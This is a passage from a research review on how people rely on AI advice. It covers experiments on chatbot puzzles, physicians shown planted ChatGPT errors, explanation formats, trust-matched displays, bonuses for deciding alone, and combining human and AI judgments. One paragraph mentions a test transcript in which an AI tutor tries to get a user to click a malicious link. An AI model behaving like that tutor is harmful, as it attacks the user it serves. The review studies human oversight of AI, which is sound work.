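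The selection problem affects one of Shaw and Nave's main claims. In their second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, and about half had 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave say that a correct chatbot "buffered" the effect of the time limit. Their pooled figures show no such buffer, because the time limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and with access to a correct one.

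The buffer against time pressure appears only when participants are sorted by how often they opened the chat. When the chatbot was right, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% among people who opened the chat at least twice, and from 52% to 34% among those who opened it once or never. But the time limit may also have changed who opened the chat, and the two groups differed in trust and in how much they liked hard thinking. The same caution applies to the paper's graph of how accuracy changes with the amount of use, because participants chose how much to use the chat.

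### Pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Both groups had one puzzle without the chatbot.

| Right answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Loss from wrong advice |
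|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pay nor feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

After opening the chat, people with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often as people without them (42.3% against 20.0%), and they followed right advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender, which is a fair description of what people did with the advice. But the harm from wrong advice, measured against having no chatbot, was larger with pay and feedback, although chance could explain the increase. Motivated people solved many more puzzles unaided, so wrong advice could turn more correct answers into errors.

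This experiment always combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. Feedback after each puzzle also tells people when the chatbot they have just consulted was wrong, which they rarely learn at work.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of pay without feedback. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

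Three of the experiments randomised both pay and access to the AI. Those who were paid earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer.

| Right answers | No AI | AI available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no pay | 28% | 10% | 18 points |
| Advice on request, pay explained once | 33% | 17% | 16 points |
| Advice on request, no pay (repeat) | 28% | 11% | 17 points |
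| Advice on request, reminder of pay at each question | 27% | 16% | 11 points |
| Advice shown automatically, no pay | 27% | 7% | 20 points |
| Advice shown automatically, reminder of pay at each question | 27% | 14% | 13 points |

Pay reduced the loss by about a third when a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. This was partly because people consulted the AI less often. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, they consulted it on average on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

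The difference between the tasks probably explains why pay narrowed the loss here but not in the puzzles. A person can solve a logic puzzle by trying harder, so pay and feedback also raised unaided scores. Nobody can work out the colour of a uniform they do not remember, so in the two experiments with reminders, pay left unaided accuracy almost unchanged and could mainly affect whether people believed the AI. Neither scheme paid people for answering independently of the AI.

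People declined to answer far less often when the AI was available. Without pay, they declined 32% of the questions when they had no AI and 2% when they did. With pay, the figures were 41% and 8%. These results come from the experiment with advice on request that the researchers later repeated with automatic advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without pay was 30 out of 100 for people with no AI and 76 for people with it.

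Advice cut the share of declined questions by 33 percentage points when people saw it automatically and by 30 when they had to ask for it. These results come from separate experiments, so the comparison is not randomised, but the questions and recruitment were the same. People asked for advice so often here that the two designs were nearly the same in practice. In the face-matching experiment, people asked on only 26.5% of the pairs, and most of them could match faces well without help. People seem to consult an AI most when they have no answer of their own, which is also when they are least able to judge its advice.

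The size of the loss is specific to this task. Newer models that the researchers checked, including GPT-5.5, got most of the film questions right. The experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often chatbots give it.

### Physicians trained to use ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. The 44 physicians who took part had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual resources and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations.

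The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration by Akhtar and colleagues (2025), *Trust or Verify?*, the cases came in random order. Three graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

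| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss is an average over all six cases and all the physicians, including cases with good advice and physicians who never looked at the advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three would be twice the average. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses on those three would then have dropped from about 90% to about 62%. But errors in some cases may have made physicians doubt the sound advice in others, which would spread the loss more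 evenly.

The randomised comparison of flawed and error-free advice shows clearly that the errors did harm. It cannot show that physicians would have done better with no chatbot, because everyone had one. Everyone had also taken the 20-hour course, so the study cannot show whether the training helped, only that it did not fully protect them from the errors.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier Pakistani trial that did randomise access to a language model. After training, 58 physicians completed up to six cases. Those with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

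The trial's abstract cites this as evidence of a "critical need for AI education". Again, everyone was trained, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The gain is much larger than the two points that Goh's American physicians got from GPT-4 without any training, but the Americans scored 74% unaided, so they had much less room to improve. Training may explain some of the difference between the trials, and the physicians' unaided scores may explain most of it.

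A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning signal instead. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of ChatGPT's recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a rating for each recommendation, which averaged the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw the recommendations alone (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

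The gain is about half the 14-point harm in the earlier trial, although the model and the physicians were different. The experiment randomised the signal, so the signal caused the gain. Part of the gain may come from extra information, since the traffic light passed on other models' assessments of which advice was wrong. Models may detect deliberate errors more easily than the mistakes they tend to make themselves, so the signal could be less useful in a clinic.

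### Choosing when to ask

Shaw defends letting participants decide whether and when to consult the chatbot. He told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that a ready-made AI answer is a poor substitute for a live assistant that people can open, question or ignore. He is right that researchers can measure how often people turn to a chatbot only if using it is optional. But the experiments can't show what would have happened if the same people had asked earlier or later.

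Shaw also advises people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it. None of his three experiments varied this order. Participants submitted one answer per puzzle, and the experiments did not record what they had in mind when they opened the chat.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* did randomise when people could use a chatbot, in a study of 393 people who wrote an essay from a set of documents. Its results support Shaw's advice when people have 30 minutes but not when they have 10. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but hardly improved those of people who began with the chatbot. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents.

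Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same across conditions, so people who always open the chatbot first may see little sign that another habit would work better for them.

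## How advice is displayed, and how trust and pay change its use

The experiments described so far mostly varied when an AI's answer appeared, or let people decide when to ask for it. Designers can also change what appears with the answer, or what people gain by following it. Researchers have recently shown people a model's two best answers instead of one, split advice on car prices by its source, matched the display to each person's current trust, and paid people extra for deciding alone.

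Any of these changes can raise accuracy, either by making people follow the AI more often or by helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Researchers can't distinguish these effects from overall accuracy alone.

### Following more often and judging better

Take a question with two possible answers. Let *f_right* be the share of right advice that people follow and *f_wrong* the share of wrong advice that they follow. In the earlier formula for the pair's accuracy, these are *r* and 1 − *w*. If a new display raises both by the same amount *d*, then

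change in accuracy = a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)·d

If people follow an AI's advice ten percentage points more often without getting better at telling which answers to doubt, the effect on their accuracy depends entirely on how often the AI is right. Their accuracy rises by five points if the AI is right 75% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by two points if it is right 40% of the time.

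The gap *f_right* − *f_wrong* measures discrimination, or how well someone tells right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts 80% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has a gap of 30 points. If both rates rise equally, the gap stays the same.

By this test, splitting the car advice by source made people follow it more but did not widen the gap. Bonuses for deciding alone made people less likely to accept advice, including good advice. The two-answer display helped people when the model was right and did little when it was wrong. Only the display that adapted to trust clearly widened the gap, but the groups in that study were small.

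### Car prices judged from photographs and specifications

Many AI systems combine several kinds of data and give a single verdict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people decide better when they can see the AI's verdict from each kind of data. The 240 participants, who lived in Germany or Austria and had experience buying or evaluating used cars, each judged whether the cars in 16 listings were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers.

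GPT-5.1 assessed each listing from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both. The combined verdict was the advice. One group saw only the combined verdict, a second also saw the two separate verdicts, a third saw the combined verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The advice appeared with the listing, so every group worked AI-first. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them.

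| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Across the four groups, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to create an error as to correct one. This was mostly because the AI gave right advice three times as often as wrong advice. People rejected 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had a limited ability to tell the two apart.

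Participants followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often with the fullest display than with the plainest, and wrong advice 8.3 points more often. Their accuracy rose by 5.1 points, compared with the 4.5 points that an equal nine-point rise in following both kinds of advice would have added. If the AI had been right half the time, the same changes would have added less than one point. No group matched the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

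When the separate verdicts on a listing agreed, showing them raised how often people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing, although Mishra and colleagues had expected a visible conflict to work as a warning.

People seem to have treated agreement between the AI's two verdicts as confirmation, although the AI was right on 75% of listings whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. The doctors whose GPT-4 assistant repeated their own diagnoses faced a similar problem.

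In a working system, conflict between sources may well predict errors, and people might learn to use it. But these participants got no feedback or guidance on what a conflict meant, and the results for wrong advice rest on only 16 listings. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. This would remove the false reassurance, unless people learned to take missing verdicts as a sign of agreement.

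### Explanations for the answer, and against it

In the car experiment, written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This hints that the explanations made people slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but Mishra and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two effects. They argue that the explanations described how the AI reached its verdict and gave people no new evidence about the car. The similarity scores in the face-matching experiments had the same weakness.

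Explanations might help people more if they also gave reasons to doubt the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school and could follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged whether eight AI answers were right, earning 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were wrong.

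One group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw one of four kinds of explanation: the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people. The acceptance rates below come from the published scores.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
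|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, the full reasoning trace produced the same gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, and the same overall accuracy (60.4%). The trace made people accept more right answers and hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted, while the two-sided arguments made them accept fewer wrong ones. Two-sided arguments are therefore the better choice where accepting a wrong answer has serious consequences. However, each rate in the table rests on fewer than 100 judgments, with a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points,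 so the ranking could change in a larger experiment.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which display helps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people model reasoning in six formats and planted errors in some of it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. They also marked sound reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred. In the meal experiment, too, people gave lower ratings to the designs that better protected them from bad advice.

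### Two candidate answers when the model is unsure

A system can offer two answers instead of arguing for and against one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* as part of a plan for checking AI work, in which an AI handles the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to people. The plan succeeds only if people can catch the AI's errors on the cases it passes on.

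The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and factual searches to graduate-level science, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its own confidence. For 191 questions on which it was least sure, the researchers tested two kinds of help:

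- Two candidates: 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and then gave their own.
- Delegation: 59 people saw the question split into smaller tasks, about nine on average. They answered the tasks the model was unsure of, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

The results below cover the 122 questions that the researchers had set aside for testing. The model was right on 46 of them.

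| Share of answers that were right | Model right | Model wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two candidates | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

With two candidates, people gained 17.4 points when the model was right (interval 5.8 to 29.0). When it was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −2.2 to 12.7). They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Overall, they scored 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%.

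Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The adoption rates support this interpretation, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence. The two intervals overlap, and the researchers report no test of whether the gains differ. There is also no sign that the display made people less accurate than those without it when the model was wrong, though it didn't help them either. In the meal and face-matching experiments, by contrast, accuracy fell when the model was wrong.

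When the researchers read through the individual questions, they found signs that people anchored on the first candidate answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right. This could weaken the comparison that a second candidate should encourage. So the order of two pieces of advice may matter, as well as whether people see advice before or after making their own judgment.

Delegation produced no such imbalance, because it helped in neither case. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower than without help when the model was right (p = 0.211) and about the same when it was wrong. By Xu and colleagues' own description, the screen showed the model's answer to each small task and its confidence, but not a proposed answer to the whole question. This conflicts with their suggestion that people overrelied less because they did not see the model's answers. People also did not write the final answer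 themselves, so the result is little evidence of how they would treat advice.

Delegation produced only wrong final answers on the transcripts of suspicious behaviour. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten tasks about gardening, the tutor's apparent subject, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

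Xu and colleagues think the imbalance matters because a human check is most useful in these uncertain cases. The check adds little if the checker sees the model's answer and usually adopts it even when it is wrong. The model's confidence also gave no indication of whether it was right about the suspicious transcripts, so a system that passes on only its uncertain cases would leave many of its errors unchecked. On the full test set of 952 questions, combining people and the model by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, far too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

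The comparison is also less controlled than a randomised experiment because the researchers recruited the groups separately. Everyone could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so some of the people without help from GPT-5-mini may have had help from another model.

### Matching the display to a person's trust

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers, but they measured trust only after the puzzles. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured trust throughout. Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for written cases. Each person answered 30 problems.

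1. The person answered alone.
2. The AI's answer and its confidence appeared, and the person could change their answer.
3. The person learned the right answer.
4. The person rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, based on everything so far.

The researchers simulated the AI, which was right on 71% of the problems. A second version for the laypeople was overconfident and right on 64%. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, the researchers compared the person's behaviour with their trust rating from the previous problem.

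Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. In all three settings, the share of people who switched to the AI's answer rose steeply with trust (correlations of 0.80 to 0.95). These correlations are based on averages at each level of trust, which smooth out differences between people, so trust predicts individual decisions much less well.

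Srinivasan and Thomason used the ratings to decide what to show next. When trust was below 5, an argument for the AI's answer appeared. When trust was above 8, people saw reasons why the answer might be wrong. In between, they saw only the answer and the confidence. Their main measure adds the rates of the two errors:

underreliance + overreliance = (1 − f_right) + f_wrong = 1 − (f_right − f_wrong)

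The sum is therefore one minus the gap, so an equal rise in following right and wrong advice would not change it.

Srinivasan and Thomason report that when people with low trust saw supporting arguments, underreliance fell by 13% to 31% across the three settings, and the sum of underreliance and overreliance fell by 9% to 38%. When people with high trust saw counter-arguments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23% and the sum by 19% to 36%. The results were in the same direction for doctors and laypeople.

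They repeated the test on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group.

| When person and AI disagreed | Same display throughout | Display matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both errors, low or high trust | 83.5 | 68.2 |
| Final answer right, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

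The gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points. This is the best evidence from the four experiments that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. One reason may be that it is usually easier to argue convincingly for a true answer, so reading an argument gives people some evidence about the question itself.

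Showing the arguments on every problem did not work as well. Constant supporting arguments lowered the doctors' accuracy, and constant counter-arguments made laypeople do worse with the overconfident AI when their trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who are always shown arguments see many misleading ones and stop reading them closely.

They also tested delays without arguments. A ten-second pause after the advice appeared, used only when trust was high, reduced overreliance. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, used when trust was low, did not help. People shown the supporting arguments also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so part of the arguments' benefit may come from the wait.

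The main weakness is the small samples. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and most of the comparisons use only the moments when trust was low or high. In most groups, fewer than ten people had enough of those moments to calculate an individual rate. The display may also have changed people's later trust, so low-trust moments may differ between groups. Comparing all disagreements avoids this problem, and the gains in that comparison were mostly in the same direction but smaller.

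The study also doesn't prove that trust causes reliance, because the researchers measured trust but did not vary it experimentally. People who know little about science might both trust the AI and follow it because they have no better option. *PaperTrail* (2026) is another reason for caution. In it, 26 people used a language model to answer questions about research papers. An interface that matched each of the model's claims with evidence significantly lowered their stated trust but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model. Time pressure may explain part of the lack of change in reliance, since several participants edited little of the model's text.

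A system used in practice would have to ask people about their trust or infer it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from the AI's recent record and the person's answers, and none reliably identified when trust was low or high. Their participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which rarely happens at work.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

Pay may change how much people rely on AI advice even when the display stays the same. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for correct answers regardless of how they reached them, and people then asked for advice less often. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (*When Thinking Pays Off*, 2026) paid people specifically for answering without the AI. They start from the idea that, because thinking takes effort, accepting advice can be sensible even for someone who would do better alone.

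Suppose a right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. The AI is right with probability *P_AI*, and the person working alone with probability *P_H*. The expected values are

accept = P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

solve = P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

so a person who wants the most value accepts the advice whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

In an invented example, a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort of solving is worth 1p to the person, who would be right 70% of the time. The threshold is 0.70 − 1/6, or about 53%. The person gains by accepting advice from an AI that is right 60% of the time, although their own answer would be better. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ for solving a problem alone and getting it right, which changes the condition to

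P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The extra term disappears when θ = λ / P_H, which is a bonus of about 1.4p in the example. The person then accepts the advice only if the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are.

The researchers tested bonuses on 180 people, 60 in each of three groups. Each person had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. The AI's answer and its confidence appeared with each image. People either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves on a screen without the AI's answer. The AI was right on half the images.

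Holstein and colleagues did not set the bonuses directly from the formula, because nobody can observe what effort is worth to a person. They set the fixed bonus so that solving every image would pay as much as always accepting the AI's answer. Someone who solved every image would finish about 15 in the time allowed, compared with all 30 for someone who always accepted, and either would get half of those right. Solving therefore had to pay twice as much per right answer. The targeted bonus offered the same total, but only on images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

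| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it alone | none | 3p | 6p if the AI is unsure |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. This rate includes both right and wrong advice, so it doesn't measure overreliance. The results by type of image come closer to measuring it. The researchers had picked ten images on which the AI did better than people, ten on which people did better, and ten on which they did about equally well.

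| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted, people better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted, equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Right, AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Right, people better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right, equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

On images where people did better than the AI, the targeted bonus cut acceptance of the AI's answers by nine percentage points and raised accuracy by more than seven. But acceptance fell much more on images where the AI did better. Without a bonus, people accepted the AI's answers 51 points more often on images where the AI did better than on images where people did. That difference shrank to 39 points with the targeted bonus and 14 with the fixed bonus, so people offered either bonus distinguished the two kinds of image less well when deciding whether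 to accept the AI's answer.

Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. A standard test on two groups of 60 would give a *t* value of about 0.5 for a difference that small, but the paper reports 5.04. The researchers weighted each person's score by its precision, and the test seems to have treated those weights as extra participants. The large fall in acceptance would still be significant in a standard test, unlike the gain in accuracy.

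The weighting also affects the size of the fall, because it gives the most weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted advice. The simple average across the three image types is 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted bonus.

Some participants collected the bonus without solving the image themselves. With the fixed bonus, participants chose to solve the image and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 17.3% with no bonus. Some of those matches came from people who did solve the image, since a correct answer will match the AI's whenever the AI is right. But participants wrote that they chose "solve" to earn the extra money when they already agreed with the AI.

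The targeted bonus slowed people down, raised the mental effort they reported, and did not increase the number of right answers they gave in five minutes. Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives about 15 right answers with the targeted bonus, 16 without a bonus, and 17 with the fixed bonus.

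## Independent judgments combined, and advice shown selectively

Even with better displays and bonuses, people still have to look at the AI's answer and decide how much weight to give it. Two research groups have proposed procedures that remove most of that work. In one, nobody sees the AI's answer, and a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree. In the other, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high, and people decide the rest.

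### A second person instead of advice

*Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary AI advice with a procedure the researchers call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If their answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgment is final.

At least one person has therefore chosen every final answer, and nobody has to decide whether to believe the AI.

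The researchers reanalysed 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, some working alone and some with AI advice. For each case, they took every possible pair of unaided answers, put the AI's answer between them and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared the tree's average accuracy with that of people who had advice.

The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gains in the table come from the researchers' statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw differences.

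| Task | AI alone | Advice appeared | Tree's gain over advice (95% interval) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | With the case | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Rearrest of offenders | 67% | After a first answer | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 83% | After a first answer | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | After a first answer | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
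| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 80% | After a first answer | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| News headlines | 52% | With the case | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colonoscopy videos, experts | 79% | With the case | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Tone of book reviews | 84% | With the case | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colonoscopy videos, non-experts | 79% | With the case | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | With the case | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

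The paper's main text gives the range of tie-breaks as 22% to 49%, but its supplementary table lists 20% for the expert endoscopists. Four of the ten intervals include zero, so the pooled result is much more certain than most of the individual ones.

In the four datasets where people answered before seeing the advice, the tree gained 3.3 to 5.8 points. In five of the six where the advice came with the case, it gained 3.0 points or less. The exception is the hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance. This pattern would be expected if people cling to answers they have already given, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that it is only a hint. The endoscopists had also diagnosed the same videos alone at least two weeks earlier. Because the datasets mix the two orders of advice, the pooled gain of 4.45 points does not estimate the tree's advantage over AI-first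 or over AI-follow.

### Where the gain comes from

The first person and the AI disagreed on about a third of the cases. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. The two procedures handled these disagreements very differently.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Advised person ended up right | Tie-breaker was right |
|---|---|---|
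| AI right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answers. This helped when the AI was wrong, but they adopted only a third of the AI's correct answers that contradicted their own. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI twice as often as advised people did. They also sided with the AI more than half the time when it was wrong.

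The tree gains 37 points on 21% of the cases and loses 33 points on 13%, for a net gain of about 3.5 points, which is close to what the researchers estimated directly from all the cases. With gains and losses of these sizes, the tree is better overall as long as the AI is right in more than about 47% of the disagreements, and in these data it was right in about 62%.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. Like conditional advice, it cannot catch a mistake that the first person and the AI share.

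The figures for advised people are less reliable than those for tie-breakers. In four datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers inferred how many had changed their minds by comparing the two groups. If every unaided person agreed with the AI on a case, the researchers counted uptake of the advice as zero, which may understate how willing people were to take it.

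### The accuracy formulas, with a worked case

The researchers wrote both procedures as formulas. Let *p* be the accuracy of a person working alone and *a* the accuracy of the AI. Let *h* be the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt, and *f* the share of wrong opposing advice that they adopt. For questions with two possible answers,

advised person = p·a + p·(1 − a)·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·a·h

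tree = p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the middle term covers cases where only the person is right, and the last term covers cases where only the AI is right. In the tree, the second person's accuracy *p* replaces the advised person's reaction to the AI. The formulas assume that people and the AI make mistakes independently.

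Suppose that people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and that advised people react to opposing advice as they did in the pooled data (*h* = 0.34, *f* = 0.20). The last column replaces the independent tie-breaker with one who is right as often as the tie-breakers in the data.

| Per 1,000 cases | Cases | Advised person right | Tree right, independent errors | Tree right, tie-breakers as in the data |
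|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Only the person right | 140 | 112 | 98 | 66 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 82 | 168 | 170 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 754 | 826 | 796 |

If errors were independent, the tree would beat the advised person by seven points and the AI by almost three. With realistic tie-breakers, it beats the advised person by four points and falls just short of the AI's 80%. The difference comes from cases that mislead everyone, since a photograph that fools the AI often fools the second person too.

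There is a simple way to see when the tree can beat the AI. With two possible answers, the AI's answer stands unless both people reject it. The tree therefore beats the AI only if, when two people contradict it, they are right more often than not. With independent errors, that happens when

a < p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is an AI accuracy of about 84%. When people tend to make the same mistakes as each other, the limit is lower.

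Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*. The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfakes, forecasting and rearrest. In five of the six, people's answers resembled each other more than they resembled the AI's.

The companion paper makes a better case for using the tree to replace panels of people. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. In the worked example, which assumes independent errors, the tree would need an average of 1.38 people per case and the vote 2.42. An organisation can also choose which kind of error to avoid by changing how readily the AI flags cases. If the AI flags every case, two people must both say no to clear one, and if it flags none, two people must both say yes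 to flag one.

### Telling good advice from bad, and being willing to follow it

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate how well someone tells a signal from noise and how readily they report one. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to people whose answer the AI has contradicted, treating correct advice as the signal. It uses two quantities:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. d′ measures discrimination between right and wrong advice, and is zero for someone who adopts both equally often. c measures reluctance, and is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

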